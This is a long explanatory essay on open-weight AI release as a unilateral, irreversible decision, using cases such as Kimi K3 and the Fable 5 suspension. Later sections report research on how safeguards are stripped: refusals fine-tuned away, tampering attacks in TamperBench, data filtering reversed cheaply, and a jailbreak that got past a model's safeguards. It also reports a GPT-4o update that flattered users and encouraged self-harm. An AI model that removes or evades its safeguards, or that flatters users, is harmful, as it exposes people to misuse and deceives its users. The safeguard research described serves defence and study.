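# Open release of powerful AI models as a decision one developer makes for everyone

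## What it means to publish a model's weights

An AI language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer's software runs enormous quantities of text through the model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. When somebody types a question, the program turns the words into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces an answer one fragment at a time. Almost everything the model can do comes from the weights, so anyone with a copy of them has the model for most purposes.

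Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on machines they control and sell access, so outsiders can use these closed models only through the services of the developer or its partners. Critics of open release object that one company makes this choice and everyone else has to live with the result. The strength of this objection depends first on what people get when they download the weights.

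### What comes with the file

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors at roughly $25,000 each, or $200,000 in total, not counting the server. Many people who can download the weights therefore can't afford the hardware to run them, but they can rent it from a cloud company by the hour. Smaller models need far less hardware. An 8-billion-weight version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, runs on a personal computer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model that fits on one server ten points below the top of a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor 23 points below. Even $200,000 is very little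 compared with the cost of developing a leading model, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Once the model runs on the user's own hardware, nobody else sees what the user asks it. For this reason, open weights may appeal to fraudsters as well as to hospitals that can't send patient records to an outside company. The user can also keep the same version for as long as she likes, whatever the developer does next.

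The user can also change how the model behaves by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. She collects examples of the behaviour she wants, and a training program adjusts the weights towards it. This takes a small fraction of the data and computing power that the original training took. Some methods reduce the requirements further by leaving the original weights alone and training only a small set of extra numbers alongside them. Bengio and colleagues mention models that users have adapted to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes.

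The same technique works on a model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring a developer uses to try to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and that tendency is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. Filters that scan questions and answers are separate programs, and monitoring needs someone who can see the traffic. A person who runs the model at home can leave out the filters and fine-tune away the refusals.

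Publishing a model's weights also makes distillation easier. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, typically by asking a strong model many questions and training a smaller model to give similar answers. This requires only the outputs, so a rival can also try it on a closed model, but that model's developer may notice so many questions and cut off the rival's access. Someone with the weights can generate as many answers as their hardware allows.

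Finally, the user can pass the file on, altered or not.

### What a developer keeps by not publishing

A company that serves its model from its own computers can watch how people use it, limit how many requests a customer makes, and close accounts it catches misusing the model. If it finds a flaw, it can repair the model or tighten a filter, and every user gets the repair at once. It can also withdraw the model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the developer of a closed model also decides whether outsiders may fine-tune it, and can oversee the process when they do. After an open release, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues write that the developer can offer an update but can't make anybody install it.

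The company may still use these powers badly, or not check for misuse at all. Customers also have reasons to dislike them. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a hosted model can change without notice to its users, and that monitoring for misuse also means surveillance of people who are doing nothing wrong. Customers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* mentions a brief ban in the summer of 2026 on overseas access to Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. A ban like this can work only when the model is offered through a service that can be switched off.

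Developers have more choices than "open" and "closed", and Bengio and colleagues lay out a range. At the most closed end, Google kept its Flamingo model entirely to itself. Midjourney lets people use its image generator through an application, and Anthropic lets customers' own software send requests to its Claude models. OpenAI went further and let customers fine-tune GPT-5 on OpenAI's machines. All of these are closed because the weights never leave the developer's control. Meta made the weights of Llama 4 available for download. A still more open release includes the training data and code along with the weights.

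Only releases near the most open end of the range deserve the name "open source", although companies freely use it for much less. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, published one for AI in October 2024. Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* explains that a developer must supply the weights, the code, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not supply the data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against this definition and found that none included the description of the data. There are exceptions, including a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

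Without the training data, nobody can reproduce the model or check what went into it, which is a loss for science. The missing data matter much less to the question of who decides for whom. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model. This seems right, because a fraudster has little use for the training set.

### Who publishes, and on what terms

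In late 2026 most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) names Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 among the leaders, with the French company Mistral some way behind. DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi also publish large models. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models most used on it in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The count covers only OpenRouter traffic, so it leaves out requests sent directly to closed developers.

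American companies have resumed releasing open-weight models after some hesitation. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight models since 2019. Meta, which had made its name in this field with Llama, published Muse Glimmer in August 2026. Users had downloaded the 30-billion-weight version 1.25 million times, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese summary of an autumn report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. According to the same report, the leading open models reached comparable scores on some tests two to five months after the best closed ones.

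Many of these models carry licences borrowed from software. The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, alter and sell the work, and require little more than keeping the copyright notice. Clubic's *La nouvelle route de la soie* notes that DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence. Meta chose Apache for Muse Glimmer, though it had attached restrictive conditions to Llama. Mistral Medium 3.5 has a modified MIT licence with an exception tied to revenue, so not every business gets it on the same free terms. 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* cites Hugging Face figures showing that over 80 per cent of Chinese models with more than 20 billion weights have fairly permissive licences.

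A stricter licence is not a safeguard, because it restrains only people who have something to lose in court and puts no technical limit on what anyone else does with the weights. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that people in China used Meta's open models for military purposes, which Meta had expressly forbidden.

### Why give it away

A company that gives away an expensive model can benefit through the other things it sells. Alibaba claims more than three billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months and over 300,000 derivative models, though Hugging Face's autumn count of derivatives was lower, at something over 170,000. According to Business Standard, developers who adopt Qwen build further models on it, and these draw in more developers. Many of those developers would rather rent a running copy of Qwen than buy eight processors to run it, and Alibaba's cloud business offers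 that service.

Chip makers can give models away because the models give people a reason to buy their chips. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than anybody else. Hugging Face observes that the two companies have tuned many of these models to their own chips, so the models also demonstrate the hardware.

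A free model also hurts competitors who charge. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a list price of $4.40 per million units of output text, against $50 for Fable 5, and it beat Fable 5 on one test of web-page design. It is hard to tell from outside whether a particular developer publishes weights to undercut its rivals, but the rivals do seem to respond to the pressure. Baidu's chief executive had argued publicly for closed models, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* attributes the change to competition from successful open models. Developers may also publish weights to attract researchers, who often like to work where outsiders can see what they have made, though this motive is hard to detect in public data.

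National policy can also influence the decision to publish weights. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the American Congress, describes a Chinese theory that AI leadership comes from getting models into use everywhere rather than from having the best one. The paper leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it out of necessity. The necessity comes from American export controls, which limit Chinese access to the best chips. A company that can't compete on capability may do better by offering its models for free.

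Some people in the field support open release on principle. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, believes developers should open the most advanced capabilities as widely as possible so that everyone can use them, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. This belief also suits Z.ai's business, but that is no reason to think it insincere.

These motives are all legitimate, but most of them involve gains to the developer or its country. A company judging whether a release is good for the world does so knowing that it or its country stands to gain.

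### The argument in premises

Much of the objection to open release applies to closed models too. A company that launches a closed model also acts alone, changes things for other people, may have misjudged the consequences, and seldom asks anyone's leave. What it keeps is the ability to change its mind. Nor is irreversibility enough to make trouble by itself. A student who uploads a small model that sorts film reviews can't take it back either, and nobody has cause to complain, because hardly anything changes for anybody else. The objection has force only when a single decision has all of these features together, which is why it concerns capable models. Set out in full, it runs:

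1. A single developer can publish the weights of its model without anyone else's agreement.
2. Publication affects other people, among them users, rival companies, governments and the possible victims of misuse.
3. Neither the developer nor anyone else can reverse it.
4. It makes a difference: it changes what people can do, or how easily, compared with the models and tools they already had.
5. The developer's estimate of whether the release does more good than harm may be wrong.
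6. The people it affects have no say in the decision.

A developer's own sincere judgement that publishing a capable model's weights would be good on balance is not enough to justify doing so.

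## How one developer's choice changes conditions for others

A decision is unilateral if whoever makes it can carry it out without needing anyone else's agreement. Suppose a developer polls a thousand security experts before publishing a model, and all of them are in favour. The release is still unilateral, because the developer could have published the model even if the experts had objected.

A unilateral decision, as defined here, is not necessarily bad. A company that publishes a model that helps defenders far more than attackers benefits other people, but it has still acted alone. The decision can also be announced in advance. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July, which gave others up to eleven days' notice.

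The argument against open release lists "unilateral" and "without consent" as separate premises because they are easy to confuse. A release is unilateral if nobody else could have blocked it, and it is without consent if the people it affects did not agree to it. If a country required developers to get a licence before publishing weights, releases there would no longer be unilateral, because the regulator could refuse, but a fraud victim in another country still would not have consented.

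K3 is a slightly less clear case of one developer deciding for everyone, because a Chinese company isn't independent of the Chinese state. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and used to advise the Trump administration, wrote that he was surprised the state still allowed companies to publish models this good, according to News Anyway's *China’s Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026). The state seems to have been pleased with the release, since two days after the launch the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) advertised K3 to foreign readers. So the authorities could probably have stopped the release and chose not to. But whether Moonshot or Beijing made the final decision, it was still unilateral for Americans, Indians and rival companies, who had no say in it.

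### How the effects reach outsiders

The effect people discuss most is misuse by strangers. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, lists hacking, child sexual abuse images, harassment, and advice on making bombs or biological weapons. Most victims of these crimes will never have heard of the model. The blogger still expects the damage to stay limited, mainly for political reasons. The median biological attack by a non-state group has killed nobody. AI will presumably make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and governments would panic and ban open models after the first small success. The blogger concedes that because such attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban would also leave the weights used in the first attack on every computer that already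 had them, since it could only stop later releases.

An open release gives defenders the same model as attackers. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2, an open model from China's Z.ai (Zhipu), as part of its response. Catherine Thorbecke's column *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) cites this against the claim that open models mainly help attackers, though one incident doesn't show how often they help each side. Defenders might also want open models because safeguards on closed models can't easily distinguish defenders from attackers. Moonshot ran several models on 80 coding tasks, some related to security. According to its own description of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and handed 13 to a fallback model,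 and the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caught ten. Academic researchers benefit from open models too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Cornell professor Yoav Artzi calls them a lifeline for academic research, including his own.

A release also changes prices, including for people who never download the model. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million units of output text, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, a comparable closed model. These figures come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets* by Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank. He points out that publishing the weights also limited what DeepSeek could charge, because if its price had been much higher than the cost of renting processors, another company could have run the same model and undercut it.

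Customers responded, at least on OpenRouter, where the share of traffic going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64 to 23 per cent between January 2025 and July 2026. The amount those models handled still grew nearly fortyfold, because total weekly traffic rose from about half a trillion units of text to 58 trillion. A start-up called Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save several million dollars. Lindy gained and Anthropic lost from a decision that DeepSeek could make without either company's agreement.

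Some government rules become less effective after a release, because governments mostly regulate companies. In February 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems, and the Czech Republic took a similar step that July. One worry about foreign AI services is that the provider, and through it the provider's government, will get users' data. But someone who runs DeepSeek's weights on a server in Sydney sends no data to DeepSeek. Taboga concludes that rules should distinguish remote services from models run locally, although a local copy can still have flaws or biases that somebody needs to check for.

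Open release also weakens controls on chips. The American export controls, in force since 2022, leave Chinese laboratories short of hardware both to train models and to serve customers. Publishing a model's weights gets around the shortage for serving customers. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) that other companies then run the model on processors they have already bought. The restrictions still make training harder, but they do much less to limit how many people use a Chinese model once it exists.

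Finally, one release can change what other developers do with their models. R1's success pushed Moonshot's Kimi app from third to seventh place in China by monthly users. Moonshot then turned to open weights, starting with Kimi K2 in July 2025, according to News Anyway. Baidu had given up its opposition to open models a month earlier, and OpenAI published gpt-oss in August. Taboga sees the American releases as partly a response to R1. The timing fits, though these companies had other reasons to publish and might have done so anyway. If he's right, a developer that considers only its own model overlooks how releasing it makes other releases more likely, with their own benefits and harms.

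The complaint that an open release affects outsiders without their agreement applies to its benefits as much as to its harms. People who benefit rarely object, so they are easy to overlook. They also tend to be different people from those who are harmed. If a model lets a hospital analyse its records in-house but also helps a fraudster cheat a pensioner, the hospital's gain doesn't compensate the pensioner. The release may therefore be unfair to her even if its benefits exceed its harms overall.

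### Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and is a 1.56-terabyte download. It uses only 104 billion of those weights for any one fragment of text, which lowers the running cost, but the host still has to keep the whole model loaded, which makes a laptop impractical. Dell lists only one of its own machines as compatible, a server with Nvidia's B300 processors.

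K3 performed nearly as well as the best closed models. By the company's own figures, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding information on the web but lost to both on a very hard general exam. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked it third overall at launch.

Moonshot released K3 under its own licence. The main restriction is that a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (quoted in Willison, 2026). Smaller companies and people running K3 for themselves don't need one. This gives Moonshot some say over large companies that host K3, provided they are in a country where it can sue them.

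Moonshot needed other companies to host K3 because it had run out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch. The American companies Together AI and Modal offered K3 from the day the weights came out, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). Willison counted seven providers on OpenRouter on 27 July. The next day, Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Alibaba's cloud business in China had announced that its own chips could run K3, and that a Chinese computing platform built on Huawei's chips had also adapted to it. Within about a day, K3 was running on hardware that neither Moonshot nor the American government controlled.

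The release affected prices less than R1 had. Most of the seven hosts charged the same $15 per million units of output as Moonshot. Prices per unit can mislead because some models write far more than others to reach an answer, so Taboga compares the cost of running each model through the same set of tests. K3 cost $2,437, less than Fable 5 at $5,631 but more than GLM-5.2 at $712. The release gave customers another strong model at a price that was already available.

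Other Chinese AI companies seem to have suffered most. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the leading open model, fell by 35 per cent, and shares in MiniMax, which also publishes open models, fell by 17 per cent. Nvidia lost under 5 per cent and Alibaba under 1 per cent. Taboga suggests that investors saw a new competitor for companies that had little to sell apart from a model. He does not claim that K3 caused the falls, which came during an earnings season, a wider drop in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. It is also unclear how much the open release mattered, because the shares fell ten days before Moonshot published the weights. Investors knew that publication was coming, but a closed K3 with the same abilities might have hurt Zhipu nearly as much.

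American laboratories responded with new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days and retook the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators think the laboratories hold back finished models so they can respond to a rival's release, but no public evidence confirms this. If K3 did lead any of them to launch earlier than planned, testing would most likely have suffered, but outsiders can't see whether it did.

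On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to develop K3, saying "We have information" that it had done so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The White House also alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips, Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Thorbecke. Moonshot still published the weights on 27 July.

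The distillation charge remains unproven. On the day the weights appeared, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that there was no evidence for the charge and that American companies distilled Chinese models too. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. That point has some weight, since the public had had access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total when K3 launched. However, Anthropic had already claimed in February that Moonshot used fake accounts to extract answers to some 3.4 million queries from earlier Claude models. If any of these allegations is true, a developer's decision not to release its weights protects less than it seems to, because a competitor can still publish a model that learned from a closed one such as Fable.

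The Americans also disagreed among themselves. Ball suggested that the administration's best move would be to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese open models, for example by having an agency hint at hidden back doors in them, so that banks and other regulated companies would avoid them. He later said he had meant this as a prediction, not advice. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, had called K3's release "concerning", but he found Ball's idea "completely unacceptable" and accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. Over a hundred technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. None of the measures under discussion could have undone the release. Sanctions might punish Moonshot, and a ban might keep K3 out of American banks, but Together AI's customers already had access and people in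 other countries could keep downloading it.

### Hard cases for the definition

Launching a closed frontier model is also a unilateral decision. Anthropic spent weeks before Fable 5's launch testing the model's safeguards with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others, but as far as the public record shows, it didn't need anyone's approval to launch. Three days after the launch, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and it complied. A closed model stays available only as long as governments with authority over its developer allow it, whereas the availability of K3's weights doesn't depend on such permission.

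Suppose instead that a thief copies a closed model's weights and posts them online. The people downstream are in the same position as after a deliberate release, but the thief decided to publish, and the developer is among the people on whom that decision was imposed. The developer may still be at fault for poor security, though that is a different fault from publishing. If the thief keeps the weights for private use, there is no public release, and the hospital and the university gain nothing while potential victims still bear a risk.

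Scientists who publish a method also act unilaterally and irreversibly, but a method mostly helps other developers, whereas released weights help everyone with access to a server. Moonshot published a technical report with K3 describing design changes that the company says make training about two and a half times as efficient as for K2. To get a model from the report, a reader would have to pay for a training run, which only a few dozen organisations in the world could do at K3's size. Anyone who downloads the weights already has the model. This doesn't make methods safer to publish. Astral Codex Ten recalls that early critics of OpenAI's plans for openness expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone who obtained one compete at the frontier. People who download today's models can use them but can't do much to develop them further.

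Releasing a weak model is as unilateral as releasing K3. OpenAI and Google publish smaller models while keeping their best ones closed, and nobody else has to approve those releases. These releases may put some pressure on prices, but they add little to what a criminal could already do. The definition is therefore very broad, and it should be. It describes how someone made a decision, and the other premises have to establish why that matters in a particular case.

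### Withholding also decides for others

A developer that keeps its weights private can do so without the agreement of anyone affected, such as a hospital that wanted to run the model on its own servers or a university group that wanted to study its internals. Withholding is therefore also unilateral by the definition above, which is probably the most serious objection to treating open release as a special case of one party deciding for everybody.

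A single developer can make a capability public by releasing its model, but the capability stays private only if every developer that has it withholds its model. If one developer does so and a competitor publishes a similar model, a hospital that wanted an open model can still use the competitor's.

If every developer held back, a small number of companies would decide what everyone else may do with the technology. Astral Codex Ten describes the choice as one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". Someone who depends on a hosted model for her work has to accept the company's prices, its rules about what she may ask and its right to read the conversation. If most people come to depend on such models for most things, the companies gain power over them that nobody voted for. Artzi, who also works for Google DeepMind but writes that he is speaking only as a professor, adds that a variety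 of models may keep people from all coming to think the same way.

Open weights remove only some of this power. The developer cannot control a person running her own copy, but market power is harder to reduce. Taboga argues that customers mostly buy a finished service, which also includes search tools, processors, support and a company they can hold to a contract, and that only a small minority can build all this around a downloaded file. K3, for example, is 1.56 terabytes, so most of its users will go through a hosting company with its own logs and rules, although they can switch hosts.

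The power to train models also stays concentrated. Artzi asks who will pay for training, since volunteers can write software in their spare time but a training run needs hardware and electricity. Chinese laboratories may rely on state support, though outsiders can't tell how much. So a few companies could supply nearly all the world's open models, and any of them could decide to keep its next model private. Users would still have the old version, but this would protect them less as that version fell behind newer models.

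Another form of the objection treats open models as what economists call a public good, something one person can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can exclude anyone. Published weights fit this description very well. Companies usually produce too little of such goods because they can't charge everyone who benefits, so a developer that withholds a model may deprive other people of much more than it gains. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping, China's president, made a political version of this case when he called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and warned of a new historical injustice in AI. The view seems right about beneficial models, but it doesn't help with deciding which models are beneficial, since nobody can exclude fraudsters either. Publishing the weights also doesn't make the processors that run the model any less scarce or expensive.

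### What happened to Fable 5

The most concrete evidence about dependence comes from June 2026. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected users. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. Amazon's cloud business then announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

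The government has never published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so what is known of its reasons comes mainly from Anthropic. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter. Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Press reports broadly agree that the government was worried about help with cyberattacks. It isn't public whether the government knew of something worse.

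The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* cites a Politico report that Anthropic had agreed to look harder for risks, cooperate with the government on new releases and report malicious activity.

Customers abroad faced something close to the situation that supporters of open models warn about. They lost a tool for more than two weeks because a foreign company and a foreign government were in a dispute over evidence the customers couldn't see. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said that the suspension had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Neither Washington nor Beijing could cut off a British company in this way if it had K3's weights on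 its own server.

But the episode also counts in favour of closed models. If the jailbreak had been as bad as the government evidently feared, the ability to switch Fable 5 off within hours would have been extremely valuable, including to people in Britain. If someone finds an equally serious problem in K3, nobody will be able to switch it off. Whether the power to switch a model off protects or hurts people depends on how well governments use it, and foreigners have no vote in that.

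### Can withholding be undone?

Supporters of withholding reply that it at least leaves the choice open. A developer that withholds its weights in July can still publish them in December, after five more months of testing, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published.

The reply is that people get used to the model they have. Companies connect a closed model to their own software, set up permissions, write and test instructions that suit it, and accumulate months of conversations that don't transfer easily to a competitor. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter traffic between May and September 2025 in which closed models handled about 80 per cent of the text. They cost $1.86 per million units on average, against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90 per cent as well. Some of that premium was surely for better service and performance, but part of it probably reflects the difficulty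 of switching. If so, publishing the weights in December won't give users back the position they would have had in July.

The leading American laboratories' later fall to 23 per cent suggests that users can move if the savings are large enough. Taboga warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and OpenRouter's customers have already chosen a service that makes switching easy, so a bank or a ministry would presumably move much more slowly. More importantly, these customers could move because DeepSeek, Moonshot and others had published their weights. If every developer had withheld its weights, there would have been no cheap alternative, and the dependence would have kept growing.

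This suggests that the reply works well for a delay of a few months when other strong models are available, but less well for an indefinite policy shared by all the leading developers. Even a short delay does some harm that later publication doesn't undo. For example, weights released in December don't help a doctoral student whose funding ran out in October.

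## Why a release cannot be taken back

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself, so the argument does not come from opponents of open release.

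A developer cannot take back a release because model files are easy to copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face deleted the page, the model would be harder to find, but the downloaded copies would still work, and anyone who had one could post it elsewhere.

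### Responding to a danger found later

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI could not have rolled back for everyone. If gpt-oss had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and a warning. This would have helped a good deal, because most people don't want a chatbot that encourages self-harm and would have switched once they heard. But a correction does nothing about misuse, because a criminal who finds a model useful has no reason to switch to a safer one.

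Even when a flaw in an open model is accidental, the correction also has to reach the applications and further models built on it, because they can inherit the flaw. Tse and colleagues point out that many applications may then fail in the same way at once.

The original developer may also never learn that anything is wrong. After an open release it has no usage records to search, so it has to rely on researchers, journalists and the police. It also cannot make users label what the model produces. A closed service can add a hidden mark to each image to show that AI made it, but someone running their own copy can leave the mark out.

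Researchers are working on partial substitutes for recalling a model. Some methods can infer from the weights alone whether one model descends from another, and others build an identifying mark into the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models among its priorities, on the grounds that nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public. These tools might help an investigator identify which model a criminal used, but they wouldn't stop anyone from using it.

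Hardware requirements provide some protection against misuse of the largest models. Tse and colleagues think misuse at the frontier is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and skill. If someone discovered a serious danger in Kimi K3, Moonshot could ask the hosting companies that most users depend on to drop it, and some might agree. That would slow down people who can't afford their own servers, but it wouldn't restore Moonshot's control, because each host would decide for itself and a group with its own machines could ignore the request. The protection also weakens over time, since processors get cheaper while the model file stays the same, and anyone running the large model can distil some of its abilities into a smaller one.

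### How long built-in safeguards last

Because a developer can't add safeguards after a release, it would need to build them into the weights beforehand and make them survive whatever users do to the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't achieve this. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or internal workings. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where a high score means a compliant, specific and convincing answer. They counted a result only if the model's score on a general test fell by no more than a tenth, since an attacker presumably wants a model that still works. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. The models had at most 8 billion weights, but preliminary tests on two larger ones, with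 32 and 70 billion, gave similar results.

Other researchers had hardened five of the 21 models against tampering. One hardening method lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the hardened model got about 18 per cent on the general test, against 45 per cent for the original. Few developers would want to publish a model that had lost so much. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Models that Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless material became more likely to answer harmful requests.

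Many of these defences did much better in their inventors' own tests than in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues, drawing on the review by Casper and colleagues, note that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while the best result in outside tests is several hundred steps. Each step trains the model on one small batch of examples.

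A little more training can undo refusal training, probably because refusal training makes a model less likely to give dangerous answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights. If so, keeping that knowledge out of the model would be a more durable safeguard.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, the fragments into which software divides text. Before training, they searched the documents for terms common in writing about dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed every document with two or more such terms, or 8 to 9 per cent of the total. A gentler version passed the suspicious documents from the last phase of training to a small classifier, a program that identified which ones were actually about dangerous biology.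 This checking used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They left out questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. On a harder version of the test, which didn't let the models compare options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

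The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text restored none of it.

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing time. The attacker would also need suitable text and the skill to fine-tune a model, which may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

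Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, ran a similar experiment on protein models, which train on protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use them to predict things such as the effect of a mutation. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so they would be easy to find. The cost of fine-tuning rose with model size, so filtering might become a serious obstacle in much larger models.

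Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, looked for a better way to filter training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power only about thirtyfold.

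The figure of 7,000 describes only how little medicine the model learned, though. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how hard it is to teach a filtered model medicine afterwards. Models with about a billion weights were fine-tuned on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. This took about 100,000 tokens after document filtering and about 230,000 after token filtering. The improvement was real but far smaller than the 7,000 might suggest.

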